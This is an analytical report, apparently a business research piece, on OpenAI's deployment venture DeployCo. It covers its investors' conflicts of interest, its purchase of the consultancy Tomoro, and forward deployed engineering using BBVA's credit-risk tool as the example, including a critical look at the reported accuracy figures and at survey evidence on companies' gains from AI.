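Suppose a firm owns 80% of a company and 10% of DeployCo. The company pays DeployCo $5 million for a system that a competitor would have built equally well for $4 million. The firm bears $800,000 of the extra cost through its stake in the company and gains at most $100,000 through its stake in DeployCo, so it loses by recommending DeployCo. If it owned 5% of the company and 20% of DeployCo, it would lose $50,000 and could gain up to $200,000. The temptation to recommend DeployCo despite the higher price is greatest when the firm has a small stake in the customer, but that is also when it has the least power over the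 decision. The guaranteed return also weakens the temptation, since it doesn't depend on any one sale.

But a private equity firm invests through many funds with different investors, so one group can pay while another gains. TPG used three of its strategies to invest in DeployCo, and only one of them, TPG Capital, is known to own Conservice. If Conservice paid DeployCo too much, investors in the other two could gain without sharing the cost. A founder or manager who owned shares in Conservice but none in DeployCo would lose money and gain nothing from the overpayment.

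TPG holds direct stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could profit from a sale by either company and has less reason to favour one over the other. It still has a reason to prefer either one to Google, a free model or no AI project at all.

An owner can reduce the conflict of interest by disclosing its stake in a supplier, getting competing bids and leaving the decision to directors who have no connection to the owner. TPG has disclosed its investment in DeployCo, but Winkelried did not tell shareholders whether Conservice had considered another supplier.

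## Tomoro, the consultancy bought to staff the company

Tomoro was about two and a half years old when OpenAI agreed to buy it. Companies House's *Company Overview for TOMORO AI LTD (15208678)*, the firm's entry in the UK company register, lists its incorporation date as 13 October 2023 and its address as a WeWork shared office in London.

Tomoro operated in London before it expanded to Edinburgh. When it announced its first Edinburgh jobs, its managing director and co-founder, Ed Broussard, said it was already working on projects "from our London office", according to Prolific North's *Tomoro to bring 20 AI jobs to Edinburgh*. AI Magazine (2026) also places the firm in London, though Turner, in *Tomoro Opens New Edinburgh Site With £10m Growth Commitment*, calls it Edinburgh-based.

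Broussard had previously co-founded Mudano, a consultancy that advised financial companies on data and AI and that Accenture bought in 2020, according to ScotlandIS, a trade body for Scottish technology companies. Tomoro's other known co-founders are Sam Netherwood, its head of design, and Albert Phelps, who moved to Singapore to run its Asia-Pacific office.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* claims that several of the founders had worked at OpenAI or with its commercial team. It also calls Tomoro "effectively the unofficial deployment arm of OpenAI" in Europe. The article cites no source for either claim and doesn't specify which founders.

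Tomoro's alliance with OpenAI wasn't exclusive. The firm describes itself as working "in Alliance with OpenAI (and others)" in *Tomoro*, its profile on the recruitment site Built In.

Tomoro had more than 100 staff by the time it opened a new Edinburgh office. Turner reported that it had quadrupled its headcount and increased its monthly revenue more than tenfold in a year, so revenue per employee must have more than doubled. Without a starting figure, it's hard to judge the firm's size from the tenfold increase, which could mean growth from £50,000 a month to £500,000 or from £500,000 to £5 million. Tomoro's first accounts were due to run only to 5 April 2025, more than a year before the sale, so they can't show how big the business was when OpenAI agreed to buy it.

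### The game-support agent

Tomoro says it launched an AI support agent to 110 million users in 12 weeks. It gave this example in its press release about the Singapore office to illustrate its usual schedule of 8 to 12 weeks from concept to live use. It didn't name the customer in the release.

The customer was probably Tomoro's client Supercell, the Finnish developer of *Clash of Clans*. Supercell's AI lead, Otto Söderlund, listed player support among the company's AI projects, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Supercell's AI masterplan explained*.

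A support agent of this kind answers players' requests for help. Some need only an explanation of the rules. But if a player has paid for an item and never received it, the software has to find the payment, check the player's account and either deliver the item or pass the case to a person. It therefore needs access to the game's records, as well as limits on what it can give away.

The only detailed figures come from *The Last Moat*, an unsigned and undated set of slides headed "Tomoro × Supercell". The slides report a 90% cost reduction, a drop in response time from about a day to seven seconds, and a volume of 40,000 support tickets a day across five games.

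These numbers warrant a lot of caution. The slides include a proposal for a larger second system, so whoever wrote them had a reason to make the first one look good. Nothing in the slides shows who measured the results or how, and Söderlund's published account of Supercell's AI work does not confirm the results.

If the volume is right, about one in 2,750 of the 110 million users would ask for help on an average day, or more than 14 million requests a year. The 110 million are the people who could use the agent, far more than the number it has helped.

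The 90% figure is also ambiguous. If it covers all tickets, a support department that spent $20 million a year would now spend $2 million. If it covers only the tickets that the software handles alone, and those tickets accounted for half the original cost, the department would still spend $11 million. Neither amount includes what Supercell paid to have the system built.

A reply in seven seconds may not solve the player's problem, and a wrong answer can make the player write again, which adds to the number of tickets. The slides mention resolution time and customer satisfaction as standard measures of support but give no results for either.

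The 12-week schedule is easier to believe if Tomoro started with something that already worked. The sources at the end of the slides include a player-support system by another consultancy, Nitor, so Supercell may already have had some of the necessary connections.

### Virgin Atlantic and Tesco

The work for Virgin Atlantic is better documented. The airline finished rolling out its Concierge, an AI assistant for planning and booking trips, on 10 December 2025 (Thompson, 2025, *Virgin Atlantic launches the future of travel planning*). Customers can type or speak to it on the websites of the airline and its holiday business.

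Virgin Atlantic says the Concierge recommends flights and holidays, answers questions about the airline's loyalty scheme and gives general help. In one of the airline's screenshots, a customer asks about the baggage allowance for infants. OpenAI supplied the models, and Tomoro helped design and build the assistant, which included adapting the airline's style of service to chat.

Virgin Atlantic's finance chief, Oliver Byers, said in OpenAI's *How Virgin Atlantic uses AI to enhance every step of travel* (2025) that the airline would judge the project by measures including waiting times at its customer centre, the share of customers who solve problems themselves, and revenue. He gave no figures for these. The interview appeared two days before the full rollout, so it was too early for results from all customers.

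Byers reported that AI had helped the airline's programmers write and test code faster. That gain came from the employees' own use of OpenAI's products, so it isn't evidence that Tomoro's work helped. Even if waiting times later fell, the cause could be extra staff or fewer disrupted flights.

Tomoro worked on a shopping assistant with the app, data science and engineering teams at Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain. The assistant suggests recipes based on a customer's diet, budget or the food they have at home, and uses purchase records from Tesco's loyalty card, according to The Independent's *Tesco enlists 280,000 employees to trial new Clubcard feature* (2026).

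Tesco opened the trial to its staff in April 2026 and planned to offer the assistant to customers later in the year. The Independent wrote that about 280,000 employees were testing it. Grocery Gazette's *Tesco trials AI shopping assistant with 280,000 colleagues ahead of customer rollout* (2026) described the trial more cautiously, as a chance for staff to try the tool and comment on it, so 280,000 is more likely the number invited. Retail IT Insights (2026) reported that Tesco planned to use staff comments to choose which features to develop and to name the assistant.

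The Tesco project took longer than Tomoro's usual 8 to 12 weeks. Supermarket News' *Tesco Trials AI Assistant To Lighten The Load For Customers* reports that work had gone on in secret since the previous autumn, so the project took at least four months to reach a staff trial. That is unsurprising for a system that uses the shopping records of millions of people, but it suggests that a prospective customer should treat 12 weeks as what Tomoro can achieve on a favourable project.

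Tesco's April announcement gave no measured results, which is normal at the start of a trial. The public record shows that Tomoro can help large companies get AI systems as far as a launch or a large trial, but not how much money those systems save or earn, because the only such figures, for Supercell, are unconfirmed.

### The terms and closing of the sale

The 150 people who were to join DeployCo were probably nearly the whole firm, since Built In lists 119 employees and Tomoro was still growing. OpenAI described all 150 as experienced, but Tomoro had also hired beginners. FutureScot reported that Tomoro's new jobs in Edinburgh were for people ranging from graduates to experienced AI engineers.

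Without Tomoro's recent revenue or profit, there is no good basis for estimating the undisclosed price.

The sale needed regulatory approval. Travers Smith, the law firm that advised Tomoro, worked on merger control, which protects competition, and on foreign investment rules. A serious competition problem seems unlikely because Tomoro was a small consultancy in a crowded market, but foreign investment rules can apply to small companies too. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, buyers must get government approval before taking over companies that do certain kinds of AI work, and a sale completed without a required approval is legally void.

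The sale appears to have closed. Slaughter and May, which advised OpenAI on the British approvals, writes that the acquisition "brought" the 150 people into DeployCo. The law firm's notice is undated and doesn't give a completion date. The Next Web had expected completion in the second half of 2026. In July, Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) called Northslope DeployCo's second acquisition, after Tomoro, but Axios was counting agreements to buy, so this doesn't show that the Tomoro sale had closed.

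### The name, the leaders and the existing clients

At the launch, The Next Web predicted that the Tomoro name would disappear within a year or two, that the firm's leaders would stay through the transition, and that the London office would become DeployCo's European hub. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention any plans for the name or the office, or any future role for the founders.

The existing clients were a large part of what OpenAI bought. Besides the three that OpenAI named, Tomoro had worked for the fund manager Fidelity International, and The Next Web listed the toymaker Mattel and the drinks company Red Bull. WinBuzzer expected the customers to transfer with the staff. In an ordinary share purchase, contracts carry over almost automatically because the company that signed them still exists under a new owner. But large customers often negotiate a right to end a contract if the supplier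 changes owners.

A client that uses another developer's models has the most reason to consider leaving. Tomoro's "(and others)" suggests it may have had such clients, though the Virgin Atlantic system runs on OpenAI's models. DeployCo could keep maintaining such a client's system, offer to rebuild it with OpenAI's models, or hand it to another consultancy. The client might also worry about giving a company controlled by OpenAI access to software built with a competitor's technology. OpenAI hasn't published a policy for these cases.

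### Why DeployCo bought a team

DeployCo launched with plenty of money but very few people. FutureScot reported that Tomoro would pay developers in Edinburgh up to £135,000 a year. Paying 150 engineers that much would cost about £20 million a year, less than 1% of the $4 billion DeployCo raised, so it could easily afford them even at three times the salary.

Tomoro took 31 months to grow from nothing to about 150 people. DeployCo could hire faster with OpenAI's name and money, but at 15 people a month it would need ten months to match Tomoro's headcount. Its first recruits would also spend much of that time interviewing the next ones instead of working for customers.

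Unlike 150 separately hired engineers, a consultancy also has managers who know how to estimate a job and notice when one is going wrong, software it can reuse, and past customers who can vouch for it. A bank deciding whether to let outsiders into its systems will probably find the Virgin Atlantic project more reassuring than impressive CVs.

Tomoro's rapid growth weakens this argument a little. When a firm quadruples its headcount in a year, about three quarters of its staff at the end joined during that year. Many of Tomoro's people had therefore not worked together for long when OpenAI agreed to buy the firm.

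The Next Web cited unnamed industry analysts who expected DeployCo to have 2,000 to 4,000 engineers within three years. Tomoro's 150 would be only 4% to 8% of that total, so they may be more useful for training new colleagues than for completing projects themselves.

### The risk that people leave

A company that buys a consultancy mostly gets employment contracts, which the employees can end by giving notice. WinBuzzer called the retention of Tomoro's engineers a "quiet execution risk" for this reason.

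At a hypothetical price of $150 million, OpenAI would have paid $1 million for each of Tomoro's 150 people. If 50 of them left in the first year, the price would rise to $1.5 million for each person who stayed, and DeployCo would also have to pay to replace the 50. The loss would be worse if those who left had led projects, because customers often trust a particular engineer more than the engineer's employer.

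Buyers usually try to keep key people by paying part of the price later, on condition that those people stay. Share options can serve the same purpose. An option lets an employee buy shares at a fixed price, and the sale of the company can make it very valuable. Employees who get all of that money on the day of the sale have less reason to stay. If the buyer replaces some of their options with new ones that they can use only after several years, leaving early costs them a lot of money.

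Travers Smith advised on Tomoro's option schemes, but nobody has published what the employees received or when. The terms are especially important because Anthropic's venture and the large consultancies want people with the same skills. A Tomoro engineer who has worked on the Tesco or Virgin Atlantic projects would be an attractive recruit.

The founders could also start again. Broussard had sold Mudano to Accenture in 2020, and by October 2023 he had a new consultancy.

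## How forward deployed engineers work, with BBVA as the example

The job title comes from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and large businesses. "Forward deployed" is a military term for troops stationed close to where they may have to fight. Palantir called these engineers "Deltas", and until 2016 it had more of them than ordinary software engineers, according to Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*

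OpenAI took up the idea much later, and accounts of the date differ. Arnaud Fournier, now DeployCo's chief technology officer, co-founded the team in about 2024 and was its first forward deployed engineer (FDE), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices*. Colin Jarvis, who heads the team, wrote that he built it in early 2025. Perhaps a few engineers were already doing the work when Jarvis turned them into a formal department.

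OpenAI published Jarvis's account, *What forward deployed engineering means at OpenAI*, on its *AI Adoption* page on 22 October 2026. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn published a translation with commentary, *在OpenAI当FDE是什么体验？* ("What is it like to be an FDE at OpenAI?"). Jarvis wrote that the team's purpose was to close a "deployment gap", his term for much the same problem as the capability overhang.

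OpenAI still has this team alongside DeployCo. In August 2026 Jarvis told the newsletter Engineering Leadership that OpenAI wanted to keep its own group fairly small and use it to learn what its products and research need. DeployCo is supposed to grow with customer demand. Most of the detailed examples, including BBVA, come from OpenAI's own team, so they are evidence for the method more than for DeployCo.

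### Consultants, sales engineers and product engineers

Suppose a bank wants AI to help it review business loans. Before the bank signs anything, a sales engineer shows its managers that the model can read company accounts. A management consultant studies the loan department and recommends changes. A product engineer at the AI company improves a document reader for thousands of customers and may never meet anyone from the bank. A forward deployed engineer builds a system for the bank, using the bank's data, and stays until loan officers use it.

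In practice these jobs overlap. Orosz describes the FDE as a mixture of software, sales and platform engineer who alternates between customers' teams and the supplier's product teams. Consultancies such as Capgemini also build what they recommend. Neely (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*, points out that McKinsey acknowledges in its explainer that the line between an FDE and a traditional consultant is blurry, and that one of the firm's leaders says the two roles are merging.

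A clearer difference is that OpenAI's engineers can ask the people who make the model to change it. Wallstreetcn's commentary on Jarvis's article describes a large telecoms company that wanted a voice assistant for customer service. The model at first scored 60 on the most important test, too low to use. The engineers used the customer's needs to identify specific weaknesses and took them to OpenAI's researchers, who improved how the model followed instructions and called on other software. After about six months the score was above 90. An outside consultancy could have reported the same weaknesses, but it would have had much less say in when OpenAI fixed them.

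The engineers usually report a weakness, such as poor reading of documents, and the researchers find data other than the customer's records to fix it. Fournier told The Decoder that OpenAI trains models on a customer's records only when the customer explicitly asks, and that these few cases become research partnerships with a long regulatory review on both sides.

OpenAI divides the job further. Its London advertisement expects an FDE to write code only "when progress or clarity depends on it". OpenAI also advertises for engineers to build the custom software alongside the FDEs (*Forward Deployed Software Engineer*). At other AI companies, the engineer often works with a product manager who handles the customer's requirements, according to *AI部署浪潮下FDE角色崛起* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article draws on interviews with managers at the AI companies Cresta and Invisible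 Technologies.

"Embedded" can also suggest more time at the customer's office than the engineers spend there. According to Huxiu's article, they need to be there for important moments such as the start of a project and the customer's final acceptance, but can do most of the other work remotely. OpenAI's London job requires three days a week in the office and travel for up to half the time.

### Diagnosis and the choice of workflows

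A project starts with finding out what the customer needs, which may differ from what it asked for. BBVA originally wanted AI to write credit documents, a task it did once a year. OpenAI's engineers suggested a system that assesses credit risk continuously, Fournier told The Decoder. The bank could then see its exposure to each borrower weekly or daily, and check its loans quickly after an event such as the outbreak of war.

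Jarvis also gives the example of John Deere, the farm-machinery maker. Deere sells a sprayer that uses cameras and machine learning to spot weeds and spray only them, which can cut chemical use by up to 70%. But farmers get this benefit only if they know how to set the machine up, so Deere needed to give each of them advice that fit their farm. The 70% is what Deere's sprayer can achieve, so not all of it should be credited to OpenAI.

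Engineers need to understand the customer's work before they can diagnose much. In mid-2025, about 15 of OpenAI's FDEs began helping a large semiconductor company with chip verification, which means checking that a design behaves correctly before manufacture. Verification can take nearly 70% of the engineering effort on a chip. Some of the FDEs had been at OpenAI for only a few days, and they studied chip design in their spare time so they could judge whether the AI's tests were useful.

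Engineers can misdiagnose a problem if they hear only from managers. A manager may describe the official procedure, while the clerk who does the job knows that a third of cases arrive with a form missing. The customer may also want to solve the wrong problem. Grokking Tech Career's *OpenAI forward deployed engineer* warns that an impressive prototype sometimes solves a problem that nobody considers strategically important.

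The customer then has to choose a few workflows. DeployCo plans to make this choice with technology teams, operators and frontline workers as well as senior managers, VKTR reported. Jarvis told Engineering Leadership that his test is whether the effect of solving a problem would be much greater than the work required.

Many candidate projects would save too little time to justify the engineers' work. If ten people each spend two hours a week on a report, automating it completely would save about 1,000 hours a year. Three engineers would work that many hours in about two months, and their time costs more. The project would make sense only if the system were very quick to build or many other departments could use it.

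The opposite mistake is to choose a first project that is too large. A bank that starts by automating every lending decision may spend a year arguing about rules and policies before anyone uses the software.

### Connecting the data and building the system

OpenAI's *Forward deployed engineers bringing AI to enterprises* calls security, permissions, compliance and old computer systems "core constraints, not edge cases". These constraints determine what the engineers can build.

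In the hypothetical bank, the loan system might need the borrower's accounts and repayment history and the bank's lending policy, which could be in three different databases. If one database lists the borrower as "Smith Holdings" and another as "J. Smith & Sons", the software may treat the names as two companies and miss some of the debt. A better model wouldn't necessarily help, because nothing in either record shows that they belong together. Huxiu's article lists poor data preparation as one of the two most common mistakes in corporate AI projects.

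Mistakes with permissions can be harder to notice. Giving the system one account that can read everything is convenient, but a junior employee might then get an answer drawn from files that he or she is not allowed to open. The engineers need to apply each user's permissions whenever the system fetches a document. They also have to limit what the system can do without a person's approval. Letting it draft a letter to a borrower is much less risky than letting it change the borrower's credit limit.

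The other common mistake Huxiu's article describes is letting AI handle every step. A language model can give different answers to the same question, which is unacceptable in tasks such as reconciling two sets of accounts. The article recommends using AI to work out the rules and then writing ordinary code that does the calculation the same way every time. In the loan system, a model could find the debt and income figures in a borrower's accounts, and a few lines of code could divide the debt by the income.

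Engineers with a deadline may be tempted to ask a model for the whole answer, because that is faster than separating the steps. The result can look just as good in a demonstration, but it becomes a problem when an auditor asks why two borrowers with identical figures got different ratings.

### Testing, release and handover

Before release, the engineers need a way to tell whether the system is good enough. They can collect, say, 300 past cases, ask the customer's experts to agree on the right answer for each, and set a pass mark. Software developers call this kind of test an evaluation, or "eval". OpenAI's London advertisement lists feedback from evals among its measures of an engineer's success.

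If the bank's 300 test cases all come from a year when the economy was strong, a high score is weak evidence of how the system would treat borrowers in a recession. Engineers can also adjust the system to the same 300 cases so many times that it does well on those but poorly on new ones. To guard against this, they usually keep some cases back until the end. A more basic problem arises if the experts disagree. If two experienced loan officers give the same answer only 85% of the time, it is unclear what a score of 95% would mean.

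The pass mark also affects how long a project takes. Getting the telecoms assistant from 60 to above 90 took about half a year. In a project with a tax company, OpenAI's engineers spent six weeks getting the system to 90% accuracy on complicated rental property forms.

Release usually works best in stages. A small group can use the system alongside the old way of working so that the engineers can compare the results. Projects often stall at this point. Md Nur, in *Double-clicking on why forward deployed engineers will be key for agentic AI*, calls turning a promising demonstration into something people use the industry's "most stubborn problem". Employees may not trust the answers, or may find that checking them takes as long as doing the work. They may also trust the answers too much and stop checking them, which is harder to notice because usage is high.

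OpenAI has described the handover in less detail than any other part of the work. Somebody has to repair the connections when the bank replaces a database, rerun the tests when OpenAI retires a model, and add new cases when the lending policy changes. If the engineers leave before the bank's staff can do this, the system will slowly get worse or the bank will have to call the engineers back. Engineers can reduce this risk by building the system with the bank's programmers from the start. The supplier has less reason to insist on this, since a customer that can't maintain its system is unlikely to switch to a competitor. The title of Activant Capital's *Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026) refers to this danger.

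The team of 15 at the semiconductor company was far larger than OpenAI's usual team of one to five. Projects last months to years. Fournier told The Decoder that much of what was then going into daily use had started six to twelve months earlier.

### BBVA's credit-risk tool

BBVA was an experienced OpenAI customer before it invested in DeployCo. Its employees had created more than 2,900 custom GPTs in five months, according to OpenAI. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular task without writing code. One of BBVA's, Credit Analysis Pro, gathered information for the bank's credit-risk analysts. At the end of 2025, BBVA and OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement to give ChatGPT to all 120,000 employees, ten times as many as had it before, and to build new systems for risk analysis and other uses.

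Wallstreetcn's *Full Push for Enterprise AI Deployment!* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 31 July 2026 on the credit-risk project. Fran Martínez López, BBVA's head of risk transformation, said his team had already worked on the application for several months when an OpenAI engineer joined. The engineer showed them a new way to build it that included a group of AI agents to evaluate and audit the output of other agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps and can use other software. The tool's accuracy rose from less than 60% to 80%.

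Neither BBVA nor OpenAI has published the design, but such a system could work as follows. One agent reads a borrower's accounts and drafts an assessment. A second agent checks the draft against the accounts, looking for claims they don't support. If the draft gives the borrower's debt as €40 million and the accounts show €400 million, the second agent sends the draft back for correction. This can help even if both agents use the same model, because checking one figure against a document is easier than writing the whole assessment.

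Take 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. To reach 80 right answers, the checking agents have to find 20 of the 40 errors and get them corrected, provided they leave all 60 right answers alone. That is half the errors. But a checker can also raise a false alarm and turn a right answer into a wrong one. If *s* is the share of right answers that it spoils and *c* is the share of errors that it catches and corrects, then:

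new accuracy = 0.60 × (1 − *s*) + 0.40 × *c*

Setting the new accuracy to 0.80 shows how much harder the task becomes when the checkers make mistakes of their own.

| Right answers spoiled | Errors the checkers must catch and correct |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 5% | 57.5% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 80% |

BBVA started from "less than" 60%, so the true requirement was a little higher. From 55%, for example, the checkers would have to correct about 56% of the errors without introducing new ones.

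If both agents misapply the same accounting rule, the second will approve the first one's mistake. If half of the original 40 errors were of this kind, accuracy could not exceed 80%, however many checkers the engineer added.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers caused the whole improvement, which may be wrong. López described a new approach that included them, so other changes probably helped. Fournier told The Decoder that OpenAI's system for BBVA, apparently the same one, improved sharply between GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.5 after researchers worked on how well the models understood documents. Part of the rise from 60% to 80% could therefore have come from a better model. To separate the effects, BBVA would have to compare the old and new designs on the new model, and it hasn't published such a test.

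### What "accuracy" could mean at BBVA

López did not define accuracy, and the tool's value depends on the definition. Accuracy could mean the share of individual facts the tool gets right, such as a borrower's debt or the date of a loan, or the share of complete assessments without a mistake. A tool that gets 80% of complete assessments right is far better than one that gets 80% of individual facts right. If an assessment contains 20 facts and the tool gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of assessments will be entirely correct (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012).

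The meaning of the 80% accuracy also depends on what BBVA compared the answers with. If it used its analysts' judgments, the tool agreed with them four times out of five, and some of the disagreements could be the analysts' mistakes. If it used what later happened to the loans, 80% might be poor. If 2% of borrowers fail to repay, a program that always predicts repayment is useless to a bank even though it is right 98% of the time.

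Rating a failing company as sound can lose the bank the whole loan, while rating a sound company as risky may lose it some interest and annoy a customer. A tool could therefore go from 60% to 80% accuracy by removing only the cheaper mistakes. It could also become much more valuable while staying at 60%, if it made fewer expensive mistakes and more cheap ones.

The accuracy figure also depends on which answers are counted. A checking agent might pass a doubtful answer to a person instead of correcting it. Suppose the tool still gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the agents send 25 of the 40 wrong ones to an analyst. Of the remaining 75, 60 are right, which is 80%. The tool would have reached the reported figure without producing any more right answers, though it would be more useful because the analyst would know which answers to check.

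The number of test cases is also missing. With 50 cases, a measured accuracy of 80% could mean a true accuracy of about 69% to 91%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to roughly 77.5% to 82.5%.

At 80% accuracy, one answer in five is wrong. That may be acceptable in a first draft that an analyst checks, and BBVA hasn't reported how often its analysts make mistakes without the tool. But the error rate matters more with continuous monitoring. A bank that assesses 10,000 borrowers once a year and gets 20% wrong has 2,000 mistakes to find that year, while weekly assessments at the same rate could produce 2,000 a week. Many would be the same mistake repeated, but analysts would still need a way to tell real warnings from false ones.

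BBVA has an interest in praising the engineer because it is one of DeployCo's investors and may profit if other companies hire DeployCo. It also describes itself as a flagship client of OpenAI. López's figures could still be true, since a bank has its own reasons to judge credit risk accurately. His account of months of work before the engineer arrived is slightly embarrassing for his team, which makes it more believable. But the figures would be more persuasive if they came from a customer with no stake in DeployCo, or with a description of the test.

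### Pay and demand

Published figures for FDEs' pay vary widely. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, puts it at more than $188,000 a year. Huxiu's article cites a Perspective AI survey of 1,500 FDEs, in which senior engineers at the leading AI developers had median total pay of $485,000, and "staff" engineers, one level higher, $725,000. Both sources could be right, because the survey's figures cover senior people at the richest employers and total pay normally includes shares as well as salary.

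At $485,000 each, three engineers cost about $1.5 million a year before travel, management or computing. A year-long project has to bring in or save the customer more than that, plus the cost of its own employees' time. A bank of BBVA's size can afford this, but a company with $20 million in annual revenue would need the project to bring in or save 7% of its sales just to cover the engineers' pay.

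Employers want experienced engineers, though junior staff could be cheaper. For its London post, OpenAI asks for at least five years of engineering or technical deployment work, including work with customers. Huxiu's article says that companies don't hire junior FDEs and prefer people who have founded a company or been through a complicated project. This makes the shortage hard to relieve quickly, because new engineers need someone to employ them while they gain their first five years of experience.

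Advertisements for the job on the recruitment site Indeed rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Forward-deployed engineer*). An increase of 800% could mean a rise from 100 advertisements to 900, which would still be few compared with the market for software engineers as a whole. Demand has spread well beyond California. *The hottest new AI job* (Lee, 2026) describes a surge of vacancies in Singapore, where the engineers work in banks, hospitals, ports and factories.

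Some of the growth probably comes from renaming old jobs. Neely reads McKinsey's explainer as an admission that the title may be a buzzword for something consultants have offered for years. A company that used to advertise for an "implementation consultant" will get more applicants if it asks for a forward deployed engineer. But renaming wouldn't explain why AI developers pay so much for these engineers.

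### Whether the work can scale

Neely argues that if every serious AI project needs embedded engineers, AI is "a services business with a software core", with lower profit margins than software. He accepts that the engineers may be needed only until standard products can do the work of fitting AI to each customer, but advises customers not to pay today as if such products already existed.

OpenAI's managers expect the work to become reusable. Jarvis wants each project to leave the next customer with less to do, and considers the job done when a customer with the same problem no longer needs an FDE. He thinks it is a good sign if the team makes itself redundant every few months.

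The semiconductor project is OpenAI's best evidence. After three to six months, the engineers had cut the time spent on directed tests (tests an engineer writes to check one behaviour) by about 48%, and some debugging that used to take weeks took hours. They had written a lot of custom code for each use. When OpenAI released a better version of Codex, its programming tool, one engineer rebuilt the system around it and turned the custom applications into general plug-ins. This removed about 90% of the custom code in each project. Introducing the system to another team then took a day instead of two months.

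These results are impressive, but OpenAI reported them itself and did not name the customer. The drop from two months to a day was for "the next team", which was probably at the same chip company. That team would have much the same data, security rules and design tools as the first. At a different chip company, the engineers would have to negotiate access and learn the systems again.

Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, half for writing code and half for interviews, permissions, testing and training. If reusable software saves 90% of the coding time, the project still takes 550 hours, and the same engineers can handle about 1.8 times as many projects. Even if coding took no time, they could handle only twice as many unless OpenAI also shortened the other work.

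OpenAI is trying to reuse work from one project in others. Its *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare* says the company uses its projects to define repeatable designs, tests, connections and operating standards for health care. Specialising in health care makes sense because hospitals buy their record systems from a limited number of suppliers and follow similar privacy rules. A connection that takes six weeks to build for one hospital might take a few days at the next. OpenAI also has a platform team whose members temporarily join projects, help build them, and turn suitable parts into software that others can use.

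OpenAI has already turned some lessons into products. Fournier told The Decoder that customers' need to coordinate several agents led OpenAI to create Swarm, a free software toolkit that later developed into its Agents SDK. Any programmer can now use the SDK without an FDE's help. The tax project could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because the method developed over six weeks for rental-property forms should make other complicated forms easier.

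Better models help too, as the new version of Codex did at the chip company. Huxiu's interviewees expect AI tools to let each engineer take on more projects, but not to replace engineers. In the longer run, they expect highly experienced people to work on the hardest projects and smaller customers to get a cheaper service. But anyone can buy the same tools, so a customer's own programmers or a competing consultancy can also use Codex to do in a day what used to take two months.

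If the lessons become products, OpenAI and DeployCo's outside investors may not gain equally. OpenAI earns money whenever a customer uses its models, whether or not an engineer helped, but DeployCo earns nothing from a customer that no longer needs its help unless it owns part of the product. This may be why the early plans reported by Reuters gave DeployCo a share of the revenue from products it developed.

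Palantir's history offers some support for both sides. Its accounts show that it lost about $580 million on revenue of $743 million in 2019, 16 years after its founding, and made its first full-year profit in 2023. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, rose from 67% in 2019 to 80% in 2024. That is typical of a software company, but it excludes the cost of some engineers because Palantir counts trial projects as a sales expense. The profits are better evidence than the margin that Palantir came to need fewer people for each dollar of revenue.

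Palantir scaled the model by turning what its engineers learned into two main products, Gotham for governments and Foundry for businesses, which it could install for one customer after another. In 2023 it also began offering one- to five-day workshops in which customers build something with their own data, replacing some trials that used to take months. But Palantir needed about twenty years to make the model profitable, and DeployCo's investors can reportedly leave after five.

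DeployCo has some advantages that the young Palantir lacked. Its engineers work with models that can write much of the code, and The Decoder notes that DeployCo has a network of investors and consultancies to find customers, whereas Palantir largely worked alone. But Palantir had its own product, which it could improve with every project. DeployCo has not yet shown one, and OpenAI owns the models its systems run on.

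## Evidence on why companies struggle to profit from AI

DeployCo's business is based on the claim that AI models are already good enough to make companies money, but most companies don't know how to install them. Other people who sell AI made similar claims in 2026. Semafor reported that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, called closing the gap between what models can do and how people use them "the biggest story in AI in 2026". The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* attributes much the same view to Fidji Simo and to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

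In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote that talk of a capability gap seemed like "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that not enough people have a strong use for the product. Evans was discussing ordinary ChatGPT users, but his objection also applies to companies. A company that earns nothing from AI may have installed it badly, or it may have little use for it.

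### How much companies have gained so far

The largest recent survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), found very small effects. Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia answered questions about their own firms between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of firms used AI. But 89% of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed the number of employees.

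Executives gave these answers from memory, and a small gain is easy to miss when prices and demand are also changing. The three years include a long period when the models were much weaker. Still, the sample is unusually good, because central banks helped recruit the executives in three of the countries and staff verified the identities of the American ones. Many business surveys rely on paid, anonymous respondents who may not be executives.

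Estimates of how many companies use AI depend on what counts as using it. The US Census Bureau's survey put the share of American businesses that used it at only 18% in December 2025, according to Yotzov and colleagues. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites another American study in which 7% of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services, but 17% reported using it in any business function. A broad definition includes many companies where a few people write emails with a chatbot, which is unlikely to have a visible effect on sales.

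In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) estimated from a survey of 734 American finance chiefs that AI had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025. This small gain is compatible with the larger survey. If 89% of firms gained nothing and the other 11% gained 5%, the average would be about 0.6%.

Companies had also spent very little. The median small company (under 500 employees) expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, or $357 per employee, mostly on subscriptions and services. If such a company had revenue of $200,000 per employee, a 0.6% gain would bring in another $1,200 per employee. If 30% of that remained after the direct cost of the extra sales, the profit would be $360, and the company would roughly break even on its AI spending.

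The median large company expected to spend $300,000 on AI. Three senior forward deployed engineers would cost about five times that at the pay the leading AI developers offer. About 30% of large companies planned to spend more than $1 million, so DeployCo has potential customers, but a typical company would have to greatly increase its AI budget to hire a team.

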